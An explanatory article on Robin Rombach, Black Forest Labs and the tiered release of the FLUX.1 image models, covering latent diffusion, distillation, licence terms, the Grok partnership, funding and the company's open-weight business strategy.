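# Robin Rombach, Black Forest Labs and the tiered release of FLUX.1

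## How Rombach and his colleagues left Stability AI and founded Black Forest Labs

Robin Rombach is a generative AI researcher and the chief executive of Black Forest Labs, which develops models for generating and editing images. He is one of the inventors of latent diffusion, the method behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. He launched the company on 1 August 2024 with Patrick Esser and Andreas Blattmann, whom he had met as a doctoral student. The company operates from Freiburg, in south-western Germany, and from San Francisco. In a speech to heads of government in June 2026, published in Black Forest Labs' *Our co-founder and CEO urges G7 leaders to back open innovation* (2026), Rombach called it a "90-person frontier AI lab".

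The company's first product, FLUX.1, had a tiered release of three versions, each with its own quality, licence and means of access. Anyone could download FLUX.1 schnell and use it for any purpose, including business. Anyone could also download FLUX.1 dev, but only for non-commercial use. FLUX.1 pro, the strongest version, ran only on servers operated by the company and its partners.

### Weights, and what it means to release them

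An image model is a neural network that stores what it has learned from its training pictures in its weights, a very long list of numbers that training adjusts little by little. Anyone with the weights, a modest amount of code and suitable hardware can run the model. *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, the 2022 notice from Stability AI, the London company that backed Stable Diffusion, describes the weights as a single file of a few gigabytes. Whoever has the file can also change the model, for instance by training it further on a small set of pictures until it reproduces a particular face or style.

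An open-weight model is one whose weights people can download, under whatever licence the developer chooses. The training data usually stays private. "Open-source" is a narrower term for models under a licence that lets anyone use, change and sell them, such as Apache 2.0. Some definitions also require the training data or code. People in the field often blur the two terms, but Rombach kept them apart in a conference conversation published as Slush's *AI of the Hurricane* (2025), where he described FLUX.1 dev as having an "open-weight license" and FLUX.1 schnell as fully open source. With an API-only model, users never get the weights. They send a request through an API, an interface that lets programs communicate, and get a picture back.

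The developer of an API-only model can refuse a request, block a customer, fix a fault or shut the model down. None of this works on weights that people have already downloaded, because they run without any connection to the developer. Anyone who has the file can copy it to others, and deleting the original download page does not affect those copies. A licence still binds the people who accept it, but the developer can sue a business for breaking the terms only after discovering the breach, and a lawsuit does not remove the copies already downloaded.

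### Latent diffusion

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. In training, the developer adds random noise to pictures and the network learns to predict what was added. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it over many steps. Latent diffusion does this in a smaller space. An encoder first compresses the picture into a "latent" representation, discarding detail that people barely notice. The diffusion model removes noise there, and a decoder turns the result back into pixels in a single pass. If the encoder shrinks each side of a 512-by-512 picture eightfold, the diffusion model works on a 64-by-64 grid, which has 64 times fewer positions. Training minimises the average of ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t)‖², where ε is the added noise, z_t the noisy latent at step t, and ε_θ the network's prediction of the noise. The older method uses the same formula with the noisy picture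 in place of z_t.

Working with compressed images saved a lot of computing. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) noted that training the most powerful pixel-based models could take 150 to 1,000 days on a V100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU). To find the best amount of compression, they trained models with compression factors from 1 (plain pixels) to 32, giving each the same number of training steps and parameters and a single A100, a newer GPU. Little or no compression made training slow, and a factor of 32 lost too much of the picture, but factors from 4 to 16 worked well. After two million steps, the factor-8 model beat the pixel model by 38 points on FID, a measure of how far generated pictures differ statistically from real ones. Their text-to-image model, with 1.45 billion parameters, scored 12.63 on a standard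 test where lower is better, close to the 12.24 scored by OpenAI's GLIDE, which had 6 billion.

This let a university group compete with Google and OpenAI. "We only had very tiny GPUs at the university", Rombach recalled at Slush, and he said the shortage had forced the group to come up with the idea. It also let more people use the result. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, Stable Diffusion ran on consumer graphics cards with under 10 gigabytes of memory and produced a picture in a few seconds. If it had needed a data centre, publishing the weights would have mattered much less, because few people could have used them.

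Rombach and his colleagues called generative image models a "double-edged sword" in their paper's passage on societal impact. They wrote that lower costs would open the technology to more people but also make it easier to produce manipulated images and misinformation. They singled out deepfakes, which they said affect women disproportionately. The passage proposes no limits on release, and the group published its trained models on the code-sharing site GitHub.

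### From Heidelberg to Stable Diffusion

Rombach studied physics at Heidelberg from 2013 to 2020, according to his SIGGRAPH Asia conference biography. He told the audience at Slush that he had started out convinced he would never need to program, but then had to write code to solve the differential equations in physical simulations. He liked how the solutions looked on screen and drifted from there to generative models. In 2020 he began a doctorate in Björn Ommer's computer vision group at Heidelberg, and in 2021 he moved with the group to LMU Munich.

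Blattmann, a mechanical engineer by training, met Rombach and Esser when he joined the same small group. In a guest lecture for Stanford's CS 153, *Frontier Systems* (2026), he described computer vision in 2019 as a niche within a niche, when generating a 256-by-256-pixel image was still a challenge. The group spent about two years looking for compressed representations that keep what matters to a human viewer. The latent diffusion paper of December 2021 lists Rombach and Blattmann as equal contributors, followed by Dominik Lorenz, Esser and Ommer.

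Stable Diffusion used this method with far more computing power. Credit for the model has been confused, partly because the public came to know it as Stability AI's. According to Blattmann, the group already had the algorithm and went looking for computers. PetaPixel's *Stability AI, Makers of Stable Diffusion, Could Be in Huge Trouble* (2024) likewise says that Stability offered computing resources after the research was out, and the start-up news site Sifted describes the company's role as helping to finance the model. Stability AI itself named Rombach and Esser, who was by then at the video company Runway, as the leaders of the work. Its contribution included a cluster of 4,000 A100s, on which the model trained for about a month.

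The release came in two steps in August 2022. ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) reported that just over a thousand researchers got access first. It also described a controversy over the plan to release the model more widely, because it lacked the filters that kept OpenAI's DALL-E 2 from depicting public figures. At this point the terms allowed only research use and forbade recipients to share the weights. Rombach and Esser's code update *Release under CreativeML Open RAIL M License* (2022) replaced those terms with a licence dated 22 August. Open Future's *Stable Diffusion text to image generator released under an open license* (2022) gives the same date for the public release of the code and weights.

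The new licence allowed commercial use. It made users responsible for using the model ethically and lawfully, and anyone who passed the model on had to pass on the licence too. Because of these conditions on use, Stable Diffusion was open-weight and not, strictly, open-source, though Stability AI called it open-source. The software included a classifier to remove unwanted pictures, but Stability explained that users could readily adjust its settings, so people running the model on a home computer could choose whether to use the filter. Stability also offered the model through a website and planned an API, but the weights it recommended were free to download. In *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, the programmer Simon Willison (2022) wrote that "they released the whole thing", which he saw as the one crucial difference from DALL-E.

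### The departure from Stability AI

Rombach joined Stability, where he contributed to the larger image model SDXL, Stable Video Diffusion, a method for generating images in very few steps, and Stable Diffusion 3, which the company presented in February 2024. Esser also joined Stability, according to *The Researcher to Founder Journey, and the Power of Open Models* (2024), a podcast interview with the founders by their investor a16z.

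News broke on 20 March 2024 that Rombach, Blattmann and Lorenz had left Stability AI. SiliconANGLE's *Three of Stable Diffusion's original developers reportedly leave Stability AI* (2024) cited two other outlets and added that Stability had confirmed only one of the three departures. According to The Decoder's *Stability AI loses key researchers and adds new API services*, citing Forbes, chief executive Emad Mostaque had told staff about the departures at an all-hands meeting the week before.

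Stability was already in financial trouble. SiliconANGLE cited a Forbes report on internal documents that showed expenses well above revenue, and an earlier Bloomberg report that the company was spending $8 million a month. A chief technology officer, several vice presidents and the general counsel had already left. Two days after the news of the researchers' departure, Mostaque resigned too, following quarrels with investors, as Fortune (2024) reported. The company laid off staff within a month, and Sifted counted more than ten senior departures over the year.

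Neither SiliconANGLE nor The Decoder quoted any of the researchers or gave a motive for their departure. Stability's financial trouble is an obvious possible reason, but the only evidence for it is that they left at the same time. There is even less evidence of a dispute over open releases, since Stability had published open models throughout Rombach's time there.

### The launch and its backers

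*From The Forest to The Stratosphere*, a profile by Germany's trade and investment agency GTAI, names ten founders of Black Forest Labs, including Lorenz and several others who had worked together at Heidelberg, Munich, Nvidia or Stability. Blattmann said in the CS 153 lecture that building FLUX.1 took about three months. "We had all the recipes", he said, and the aim was an image model ten times better than anything available, starting with hands that had five fingers.

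Black Forest Labs (2024) announced the company, its funding and the three FLUX.1 models together on 1 August. The seed round came to $31 million and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, also known as a16z, led it. The company named five individual investors:

- Brendan Iribe, a co-founder of the virtual-reality company Oculus
- Michael Ovitz, a co-founder of the Hollywood talent agency CAA
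- Garry Tan, the head of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator
- Timo Aila, a researcher in image generation at Nvidia
- Vladlen Koltun, a computer vision researcher

The venture firms General Catalyst and MätchVC provided follow-up money, but the company did not disclose the amounts. Latham & Watkins (2024), the law firm that acted for the company, published the same total, lead investor and five names a few days later. Ovitz also joined the advisory board, for his experience of the entertainment business. Matthias Bethge, a German professor, joined it too. He is a pioneer of neural style transfer, which redraws one picture in the style of another. By October 2026 the company had raised more than $450 million, according to Move the Needle's *Black Forest Labs widens access to AI image generation with FLUX 3* (2026).

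In its launch post, written in the company's voice rather than Rombach's, Black Forest Labs argued that widely accessible models help researchers to innovate and collaborate, and that they "increase transparency, which is essential for trust and broad adoption". The company mentioned safety once, when it hoped that wide availability would "enhance trust in the safety of these models". It did not discuss misuse in the post, or what people might do with weights that nobody could take back.

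### The investor's case

Andreessen Horowitz published its own argument on the same day to explain its investment. The lead author, Anjney Midha, had begun working with the founders while trying to bring Stable Diffusion's abilities to the chat platform Discord, and he introduced Blattmann as a close friend in the CS 153 lecture.

*Investing in Black Forest Labs* (Midha, Mascorro and colleagues, 2024) describes a supply chain problem. The investors called training a base image model the "first mile" and turning it into something a designer or film studio wants to use the "last mile". They argued that developers who are good at the last mile should not have to become experts in generative modelling, and so need someone to supply strong base models they can build on. They cited Stable Diffusion as evidence that developers would do so, since nine of the ten most downloaded text-to-image models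 on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, derived from it. Black Forest Labs would "release core models with permissive licenses" and earn money from paid API access and custom work for large companies. The investors expected openness to bring a wider range of applications, improvements from outside, and more trust, since independent researchers could check the models for bias.

The download figures are good evidence of demand, but not of revenue. Stability had backed the most popular open image model and was still spending more than it earned. The investors also did not explain why a customer would pay for an API when a capable model was free to download. Midha offered part of an answer two years later, in the CS 153 lecture. Tastes in pictures vary widely between audiences, so a large customer will value a model it can adapt to its own users, and Midha said a supplier can build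 a very large business on that. He thought closed models had the advantage where customers all want much the same thing.

The company also promised permissive licences, but of the three FLUX.1 models it released that day, only schnell had one.

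## The three FLUX.1 models and what each licence allowed

Black Forest Labs made the two downloadable models, dev and schnell, from pro, which it kept on servers. *FLUX*, the introductory page of the company's code repository, lists pro as "the base model", dev as a "guidance-distilled variant" and schnell as a "guidance and step-distilled variant". Distillation means training one model to reproduce the output of another in fewer steps or with less computation. The table gives the terms as they stood in August 2024.

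| | FLUX.1 pro | FLUX.1 dev | FLUX.1 schnell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can hold the weights | No user; the model runs on servers of the company and its partners | Anyone who accepts the licence | Anyone |
| Licence | None for the weights; paid API access | FLUX.1 dev Non-Commercial License | Apache 2.0 |
| Commercial use | Yes, for a fee | Of the model, only with a separate licence; of the pictures, yes, with exceptions | Yes, free |
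| Quality, according to the company | Highest | Close to pro | Below dev, but ahead of other few-step models |
| Steps per picture | Not disclosed | 50 in the company's example | 1 to 4 |
| Control the company kept | It can refuse requests, block users, or change or withdraw the model | It can end a user's licence and sue, but cannot recall the file | Almost none |

### The design they share

At launch, Black Forest Labs said "all public FLUX.1 models" had 12 billion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. That is about eight times as many as the text-to-image model in the 2021 latent diffusion paper had. Anyone can check this figure for dev and schnell. It is less clear whether "public" included pro, whose size nobody outside the company can check.

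Much of what outsiders know about the design comes from *Demystifying Flux Architecture* (Greenberg, 2025), which reconstructs it from the code the company published for running the models. FLUX.1 removes noise from a compressed picture, as Stable Diffusion does, but it uses a transformer, the kind of network behind large language models. Early versions of Stable Diffusion used an older design called a U-Net. A transformer works on a list of tokens, and an operation called attention lets each token draw information from all the others.

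The encoder shrinks each side of a picture eightfold, so a 1024 × 1024 pixel picture becomes a 128 × 128 grid. Each position on the grid has 16 numbers, compared with 4 in the original latent diffusion design. The software groups the positions into two-by-two squares, which gives 64 × 64 = 4,096 image tokens. Two existing text encoders process the prompt. OpenAI's CLIP produces one summary of the whole text, and Google's T5 produces up to 512 text tokens. Image and text tokens pass together through 19 "double-stream" blocks, which have separate weights for pictures and words, and then through "single-stream" blocks, which use the same weights for both.

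The company confirmed the outline in *FLUX.1 Kontext* (Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, 2025), a paper Rombach co-wrote about a later editing model. The paper lists 38 single-stream blocks and shows how much the extra numbers per position improved reconstruction. The researchers compressed and restored 4,096 photographs, then measured how close each result came to the original. The FLUX encoder and decoder scored 31.1 on PSNR, a standard measure of fidelity where higher is better, compared with 25.0 for Stable Diffusion's original pair.

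The company trained FLUX.1 by flow matching. Take a compressed picture x and some random noise ε, and mix them:

z_t = (1 − t)x + tε

The mixture z_t is the clean picture x at t = 0 and pure noise ε at t = 1. Between them it moves in a straight line with velocity ε − x. The network learns to predict that velocity from the mixture, the time and the prompt c by minimising the average of ‖v_θ(z_t, t, c) − (ε − x)‖². To make a new picture, the model starts from noise at t = 1 and moves against the predicted velocity until it reaches t = 0. The launch post describes diffusion as a special case of this method.

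If the prediction were exact, one step would be enough, because ε − (ε − x) = x. But it is never exact at the start, because many pictures could lie behind the same noise and the network can only predict the average direction towards them. One big step would produce a blur, so the sampler takes a short step, runs the network again on the slightly clearer result, and repeats.

### How distillation made dev and schnell

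Repeated steps are slow, and a technique called guidance doubles the work. Image models tend to follow a prompt only loosely, so at each step the sampler normally runs the network twice, once with the prompt and once without, and exaggerates the difference:

v = v_without + w(v_with − v_without)

When w is 1, this is just the ordinary prediction with the prompt. A higher w pushes the picture harder towards the text.

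Guidance distillation removes the second pass by training a new model, the student, to take w as an extra input and produce the combined result in a single pass. Rombach co-authored the paper that Greenberg cites for this technique. Black Forest Labs' model card, *FLUX.1 dev*, confirms that the company used guidance distillation for dev, and its sample code runs 50 steps with w set to 3.5.

Schnell, German for "fast", also needs far fewer steps. According to Black Forest Labs' model card, *FLUX.1 schnell*, the model makes a picture in one to four steps and was trained with latent adversarial diffusion distillation. In adversarial training, a second network learns to tell the student model's output from the output it is supposed to match, and the student learns to produce output that the second network can't tell apart. This penalises the blur that a long step would otherwise leave. The second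 network compares compressed pictures, so they don't have to be decoded into pixels first.

Ordinary guidance takes two passes through the network per step, so 50 steps need 100 passes. A guidance-distilled model such as dev needs 50 passes for the same number of steps, and schnell at four steps needs 4. If a pass took a fifth of a second, an image would take 20 seconds with ordinary guidance, 10 seconds with dev and 0.8 seconds with schnell. The first figure is for a generic undistilled model, since the company did not disclose how many steps pro took. Batifol and colleagues put ordinary sampling at 50 to 250 guided evaluations of the network, so 50 steps is at the low end.

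Distillation made the models faster but did not reduce the memory they needed. The sample code stores each parameter in two bytes, so the 12 billion parameters take up 24 gigabytes in both schnell and dev. Hindustan Times' *FLUX.1 image generator may worry DALL-E 3* described schnell as smaller than pro, but the company gave one size for all its public models. The largest consumer graphics cards of the time had only 24 gigabytes of memory, and the text encoders and calculations need room too. The company's sample code handles this by moving idle parts of the model to the computer's main memory. Storing each parameter in one byte would cut the parameters to 12 gigabytes, with some loss of precision. Stable Diffusion had run in under 10 gigabytes without these measures, but in 2024 more people could download schnell and dev than could run them at home.

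### How good the company said they were

In its launch post, Black Forest Labs claimed that pro and dev both beat Midjourney v6.0, OpenAI's DALL·E 3 HD and Stability's SD3-Ultra on visual quality, following the prompt, handling different picture shapes, rendering text, and variety. It claimed that schnell also beat Midjourney v6.0 and DALL·E 3 HD, although neither was a few-step model. The comparisons used Elo ratings, which rank models by how often people prefer one model's picture to another's.

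The company ran these tests itself, but an outside ranking gave a similar order. *Out of the Black Forest*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that pro, dev and schnell ranked first, second and fifth on the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. Newer models have long since overtaken all three, but the ranking matters for the release strategy because in August 2024 people could download dev, the second-best image model on that leaderboard.

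### What the licences allowed

Schnell is licensed under Apache 2.0, which lets businesses use it without asking or paying. People who pass it on only have to include the licence and keep the copyright notices. The licence has no list of forbidden uses, and the developer cannot withdraw permission from people who keep to its terms.

Black Forest Labs released dev under a licence it wrote itself, the *FLUX.1 dev Non-Commercial License*. The first version has no date or number, but the same wording was circulating by October 2024. Users had noticed version 1.1 by late June 2025, in a discussion titled *Licence v-1.1 removes “commercial outputs” line*. Version 2.0 came with the successor model, FLUX.2 dev, in November 2025.

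The 2024 dev licence set different terms for the model and the pictures it made. Individuals could use the model for research, study, entertainment and hobbies, as long as the use was unconnected with a business or job. Companies could test and evaluate it, and use it for non-commercial research, but only outside their production systems. Charities could use it for charitable purposes. Any use that earned revenue or involved "direct interactions with or impacts on end users" counted as commercial. A design studio could try dev on an office computer, but to offer it to customers through a website, even for free, it needed a separate licence. Black Forest Labs could refuse that licence or grant it for a fee, a royalty or a share of revenue.

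People could also retrain dev and share the altered version if they attached the licence and a notice. The altered version stayed under the same restrictions. Hobbyists could therefore build styles and tools around the model, but no business gained the right to sell them.

One clause was looser about pictures. The company claimed no ownership of what users generated and let them use the pictures for any purpose, "including for commercial purposes", except where the licence expressly prohibited it, as it did for training a model to compete with dev. On this reading, someone could generate a poster at home and sell it. But the definition of non-commercial use excluded anyone who received payment "arising from the use of the model or its output", and another clause banned commercial use of "any data produced by" the model. These three passages are hard to reconcile.

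On the model's discussion page, MichaelBarryUK soon asked in *Commercial?* whether commercial use was allowed, and suggested that selling access to the model was commercial but selling pictures made with it was fine. Someone from Black Forest Labs replied only that the licence covered the matter, and closed the discussion. Another user then asked whether a retrained version could be used commercially and got no answer there. Under the licence, a retrained model stays non-commercial, but its pictures count as output like any others. In the model card, the company allows output to be used for personal, scientific and commercial purposes.

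The licence also banned some uses of dev whether or not they were commercial, including military purposes, surveillance, biometric processing, and anything that broke the law or infringed other people's rights. Users could not remove security measures or switch on functions that the company had disabled. The model card adds further bans, including on the exploitation of minors, non-consensual nudity, harassment and large-scale disinformation. VentureBeat, a technology news site, mentioned bans on false information and non-consensual imagery in its launch-day report, so rules of this kind were in place from the beginning.

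The company relied on contract law to enforce the licence. A breach ended the licence automatically, and the company could also end it at any time by giving notice, after which the user had to stop using the model. Users had to cover the company's losses from claims over their use of dev or its pictures. Anyone who sued on the ground that the model infringed their own copyright lost the licence the day they filed. These terms could matter a great deal to a business with a legal department, but they would do little to stop an anonymous person making sexual deepfakes on a home computer.

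### What the company withheld

Black Forest Labs withheld its training data as well as the weights of pro. Four days after the launch, PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator Made by Stable Diffusion Inventors on Par With Midjourney* (2024) noted that the company had not said what it trained on, and repeated Ars Technica's suggestion that it had probably scraped huge numbers of images from the internet without permission. The guess is plausible for an image model of this size, but neither outlet had direct evidence. Hindustan Times could not confirm whether the data included copyrighted work.

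FLUX.1's training data was less open than its predecessor's. As Greenberg notes, the first versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on subsets of LAION-2B, a published collection of links to images with captions, so outsiders could look up what the collection contained. They could not do this for any FLUX.1 model, even schnell, which had the most liberal licence. The company published code for running the models but not for training them.

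In the launch post the company promised a more detailed technical report "in the near future". In mid-2025 Greenberg still found no official technical documentation, and listed the dataset, training schedule and settings as undisclosed. The Kontext paper is the nearest thing to the promised report. It describes the architecture of FLUX.1 in about two paragraphs before turning to the editing model, and does not identify the images used to train FLUX.1. The European Open Source AI Index, which rates how open AI models are, found no preprint for FLUX.2 dev either, only a blog post.

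### The reasons given in August 2024

The launch post explains in one sentence why there were three models, saying the company wanted "to strike a balance between accessibility and model capabilities". It did not explain why the two should conflict. A stronger model is no harder to upload than a weaker one, and dev and schnell were the same size. The conflict makes sense if the company needed something to sell. The post supports this reading, since it invites businesses to get in touch about using dev commercially and offers large companies customised versions of pro. Two months later, in *Announcing FLUX1.1 pro and the BFL API* (2024), the programmer Simon Willison called the tiers "a potentially workable business model". But the company did not spell out this commercial reasoning in August 2024, and Rombach's own fuller account dates from 2025.

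The company argued for openness at launch on grounds of research, transparency and trust, and added in dev's model card that open weights would help artists develop new ways of working. These reasons for releasing weights apply to pro as much as to the other two models. The transparency argument is also weaker because the company did not disclose its training data. Researchers who have the weights can test how a model behaves, for example whether it draws doctors as men, but they cannot see whose photographs it learned from. Neither pro nor dev, the two best models, came with the permissive licence that Midha and colleagues had promised for core models.

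Few of Rombach's own words from this period are on record. He told Hindustan Times that the plan was to build high-quality models and "make them available to the broadest audience possible", which closely matches the wording of the launch post. He, Blattmann and Esser also appeared on their investor's podcast on 16 August and, according to a16z, explained the benefits of releasing open models and sharing research.

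The tiers would have been a poor safety measure, and the company did not present them as one in its launch post. It said dev came close to pro in quality, so keeping pro on a server denied a determined abuser very little. Schnell, which generated images fastest, had a licence with no restrictions on use.

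## How the tiers worked as a business, August 2024 to December 2025

### FLUX in Grok

FLUX.1 reached a mass audience about two weeks after its launch, when Elon Musk's company xAI added image generation to Grok, the chatbot it offers to paying subscribers of his social network X. heise's *xAI releases Grok-2 with controversial image generation* quotes xAI's announcement: "We are experimenting with their Flux.1 model".

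Within hours users were posting pictures that other companies' products would have refused to make. In NPR's *X's chatbot can now generate AI images* (2024), reporters produced what looked like security-camera footage of people stuffing ballot boxes, less than three months before the US presidential election. ChatGPT Plus refused the same prompt. The Guardian generated images of Kamala Harris, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Taylor Swift in lingerie, according to Axios' *Musk's Grok bot generates AI images with few limits* (2024).

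Grok had some limits, but they were inconsistent and changed from day to day. Goldman (2024), in *Elon Musk touts uncensored AI images on X's chatbot*, described asking several times for a nude Taylor Swift and getting a clothed one each time. Grok would not show Harris in handcuffs, but it put Barack Obama in a coffin. On Wednesday users posted nudes they said came from Grok, but on Thursday NPR's reporters could not make any. By Friday Grok had stopped drawing people with guns, unless the user asked for a "model gun".

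NPR could not tell whether X or Black Forest Labs was adding these limits, and neither company answered its questions. Both also declined to respond to Bloomberg's Metz (2024) for *This tiny startup is helping Musk's Grok with image generation*. None of these reporters identified which FLUX.1 tier Grok used, so it is unclear whether Black Forest Labs could filter the requests itself.

The changing refusals suggest filters around the model, since retraining it overnight would have been much harder. xAI later replaced FLUX with its own image model, Aurora, and heise's *xAI integrates new image generator Aurora into Grok* found that it seemed to have just as few guardrails. This suggests that xAI's policy was a large part of the reason for the lack of guardrails. Black Forest Labs still had some responsibility, because it supplied a model that could make these pictures and chose to work with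 xAI. Axios thought the company had built FLUX with few of its competitors' safeguards. The company's terms of service forbade users to pass off a picture as a photograph of a real event, but that rule covered only what users claimed about a picture after Grok had made it.

An API-only tier gives the developer control only if the developer exercises it, and a partner that builds the product decides much of what the public can make. The partnership brought Black Forest Labs a lot of publicity. It had ended by April 2025, according to a headline on Sifted's *Black Forest Labs* page.

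### Rombach's explanation of the tiers

Rombach gave his fullest account of the business in November 2025, on stage at the start-up conference Slush with Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face. Wolf asked why Black Forest Labs had released several versions when a company such as Google or OpenAI would offer one large model. Rombach said the combination had worked for developers and "for us as a business model". In Slush's recording, he called the free versions a "really good top of funnel" because developers who started with them went on to use pro.

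The tiers form a sales funnel, a path from the many people who hear of a product to the few who pay for it. A developer can download dev for free, try it, and perhaps train it on an employer's product photographs. To use the result in a commercial product, the employer has to buy a licence for dev or switch to the paid API. Schnell is free for businesses too, so it can bring in money only indirectly, by making the company better known or leading users to want a stronger model.

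Rombach also called open source "really nice marketing" that brings "massive distribution", provided the model is good. He said the founders' earlier experience had made it clear that they had to work this way, and that a new model company had no other way to reach so many people. He thought the interesting part was offering several tiers rather than a single open model. He also wanted the company to earn money so that it would have "sustainable funding for our own research". (The machine-made transcript puts this last remark under Wolf's name, but it answers a question about building Black Forest Labs, so it is almost certainly Rombach's.)

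Andreas Blattmann described the strategy similarly a few months later. "Open source is just a very good way of extending a funnel", he told Lazarus (2026) in *The AI startup that has quietly become one of Europe's most valuable*. He recalled that early users had adapted the models to place products in new scenes, which was already marketing work businesses would pay for.

Rombach's reasons at Slush were distribution, sales and money for research, not safety. They explain the tiers much better than the launch post's brief remark about balancing accessibility and capability. But his claim that there was no other way goes too far. Midjourney found a large paying audience without releasing its weights, although it sold pictures to individuals and Black Forest Labs wanted developers to build on its models.

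Wolf added that a company can't release one open model and live off the attention, because developers lose interest unless new versions, smaller versions and documentation keep coming. He gave the example of the Chinese developer of GLM, which released an open model, went closed for two years and found that people had forgotten it. If he is right, Black Forest Labs has to keep giving models away to keep attracting developers who may become paying customers.

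### Downloads, contracts and investment

Wolf put downloads of all the open models from Rombach's team at about half a billion. That total covers more than FLUX, since it includes Stable Diffusion and other work from before Black Forest Labs existed. The number of people who downloaded the models is smaller, because one developer can download a model many times and automated systems download it again whenever they set up a new machine. Still, the total shows that the team knew how to get its models widely used.

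The largest known contract was with Meta. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Pay $140 Million to Use Black Forest Labs AI* (2025) reported that Meta would pay $35 million in the first year and $105 million in the second. The figures came from an unnamed person familiar with the deal, and neither company would comment. The Mainstream (2025) cited a source for $96.3 million in annual recurring revenue as of August 2025, meaning the yearly value of continuing payments at that month's rate. The same source put the total value of the company's contracts at about $300 million, including deals with Adobe, Canva and Snap. Meta's contract would be almost half of that total. Sacra's *Black Forest Labs* presents the same revenue figure as the research firm's own estimate, but it may well rest on the same leak.

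On 1 December 2025 the company announced that it had raised $300 million at a valuation of $3.25 billion, according to Tech.eu's *Black Forest Labs secures $300M Series B at $3.25B valuation* (2025). The valuation was about 34 times the reported recurring revenue, so investors were paying mostly for expected growth. One of the two lead investors was AMP, the firm of Anjney Midha, who had made the case for the company at Andreessen Horowitz in 2024. Canva was both a customer and an investor. Rombach told the newspaper Handelsblatt that more investors had wanted to join than the company could handle, according to GTAI's *German Start-Up Joins AI Elite*.

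These figures show that Black Forest Labs could give away strong models and still sign large customers, which Stability AI had struggled to do. They don't show how many of those customers came because of the free models. Meta might have approached the company because its engineers had tried dev, because FLUX.1 topped a leaderboard, or because the founders had invented latent diffusion. It is also unclear whether Meta bought API access, a licence to hold weights or custom work.

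Rombach told Lazarus that the business was split roughly evenly between products billed by use and traditional licences for large companies. The licensing half fits his account best, since a business that licenses dev is paying for a model it could have tried for free. But he did not say how much of that half came from dev. The company would not give revenue figures, so outsiders cannot tell how much it earns through hosting companies such as fal and Replicate, which run FLUX models for their own customers.

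Black Forest Labs could test the funnel directly by checking how many paying customers had downloaded dev before they signed, but it has not published any such data.

### How the tiers changed

Black Forest Labs released one model of each kind on the same day in August 2024, but it did not continue this practice. The next model, FLUX1.1 pro, was available only through the API, at $0.04 an image according to VentureBeat.

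| Release | API only | Downloadable, non-commercial | Apache 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1, August 2024 | pro | dev | schnell |
| FLUX1.1, October 2024 | pro | None | None |
| FLUX.1 Kontext, May and June 2025 | pro, max | dev, about a month later | None |
| FLUX.2, November 2025 | pro, flex | dev | Encoder and decoder only; klein promised |

FLUX.1 Kontext edits pictures. A user can upload a portrait and ask for a different background, then different clothes, while the face stays recognisably the same. Rombach said in a Black Forest Labs press release that each edit of a one-megapixel picture took three to five seconds. Dataconomy (2025) reported that the company launched two API-only versions in May 2025 and at first gave the dev weights only to a private group for research and safety testing. Paying customers therefore got Kontext before the public could download it.

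The model card, which NVIDIA reproduces, describes more safety work than anything Black Forest Labs had published at its launch. The company filtered sexual and other unsuitable images from the main training data. It then worked with the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, to remove known child sexual abuse material (CSAM) from the data for later training. It also trained the model further to make it less likely to produce CSAM or non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), which includes sexual deepfakes of real people. Outside evaluators tried to make 21 intermediate versions of Kontext pro and dev produce such material, and then tested the versions intended for release. The company reported "very high resilience" and said it had approved releasing the weights on that basis, but the card gives no failure rates.

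This was a reason for releasing dev unrelated to sales. The question is more pressing for an editing model, because someone can start from a photograph of a real person.

### The 2025 licence and its filter rule

When Black Forest Labs published the Kontext dev weights in late June 2025, it also revised the non-commercial licence and opened an online shop for commercial ones, so businesses no longer had to negotiate before using dev in a product. Prices started at $999 a month, according to The Decoder's *Black Forest Labs opens its AI image model FLUX.1 context dev*. That would have bought about 25,000 pictures from FLUX1.1 pro at $0.04 each. A company that made only a few thousand pictures a month would usually do better with the API, which also didn't require its own hardware. A licence made more sense for a company that made a large number of pictures, or wanted to adapt the model or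 keep its images in-house.

Under the non-commercial licence, anyone using Kontext dev had to run content filters or have a person review the output. The company supplied filters with the code and said it might approach known users at random to check compliance, but it could not check users it didn't know about. On its own API, the company ran filters for CSAM and NCII that customers could not adjust or remove.

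Paying customers accepted closer supervision. Black Forest Labs' *Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* (2025) also required filters or review, and required customers to report data such as the number of images they generated. Customers could build dev into their own applications but could not resell access to it through an API, which protected the company's API business. They had to delete the model when the licence ended, or earlier if the company told them to. These terms gave Black Forest Labs more information about legitimate businesses than about the anonymous users who posed the greater risk.

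The revision did not settle whether people could sell pictures made with the free version. In the user discussion *Licence v-1.1 removes "commercial outputs" line*, one person noted that the explicit permission to use pictures commercially was gone from the licence, although it was still in the model card. Another replied that the new definition of non-commercial use no longer mentioned income from pictures, which seemed to favour users. But the licence kept the old ban on commercial use of "any data produced by" the model. The second user thought the ban was aimed at people who sell access to the model under the guise of selling pictures, and told the company to hire better lawyers. Nobody from Black Forest Labs answered in the thread. A freelancer who wanted certainty would have had to buy a licence or use another model.

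### FLUX.2 and "open core"

Black Forest Labs' launch post, *FLUX.2* (25 November 2025), introduced two API-only models. Pro was meant to give the best quality quickly, while flex let developers choose the number of steps and the strength of guidance. The company released the weights of dev under a new non-commercial licence and promised a smaller model, klein, under Apache 2.0. Until klein arrived, businesses could freely use only FLUX.2's encoder and decoder, which compress and restore pictures. VentureBeat pointed out that companies could build their own systems around this part and then switch between image models without redoing the rest. That helps users and also makes it easier for them to move to a paid FLUX model later.

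FLUX.2 dev has 32 billion parameters, up from 12 billion in FLUX.1 dev. At two bytes each, they take up 64 gigabytes, and the model also relies on a 24-billion-parameter language model to interpret prompts and reference images. The company worked with Nvidia on a version that stores each parameter in one byte, which still needs 32 gigabytes for the image model alone. Anyone could still download dev, but it was harder to run at home, which gave hobbyists more reason to wait for klein and businesses more reason to pay for the API.

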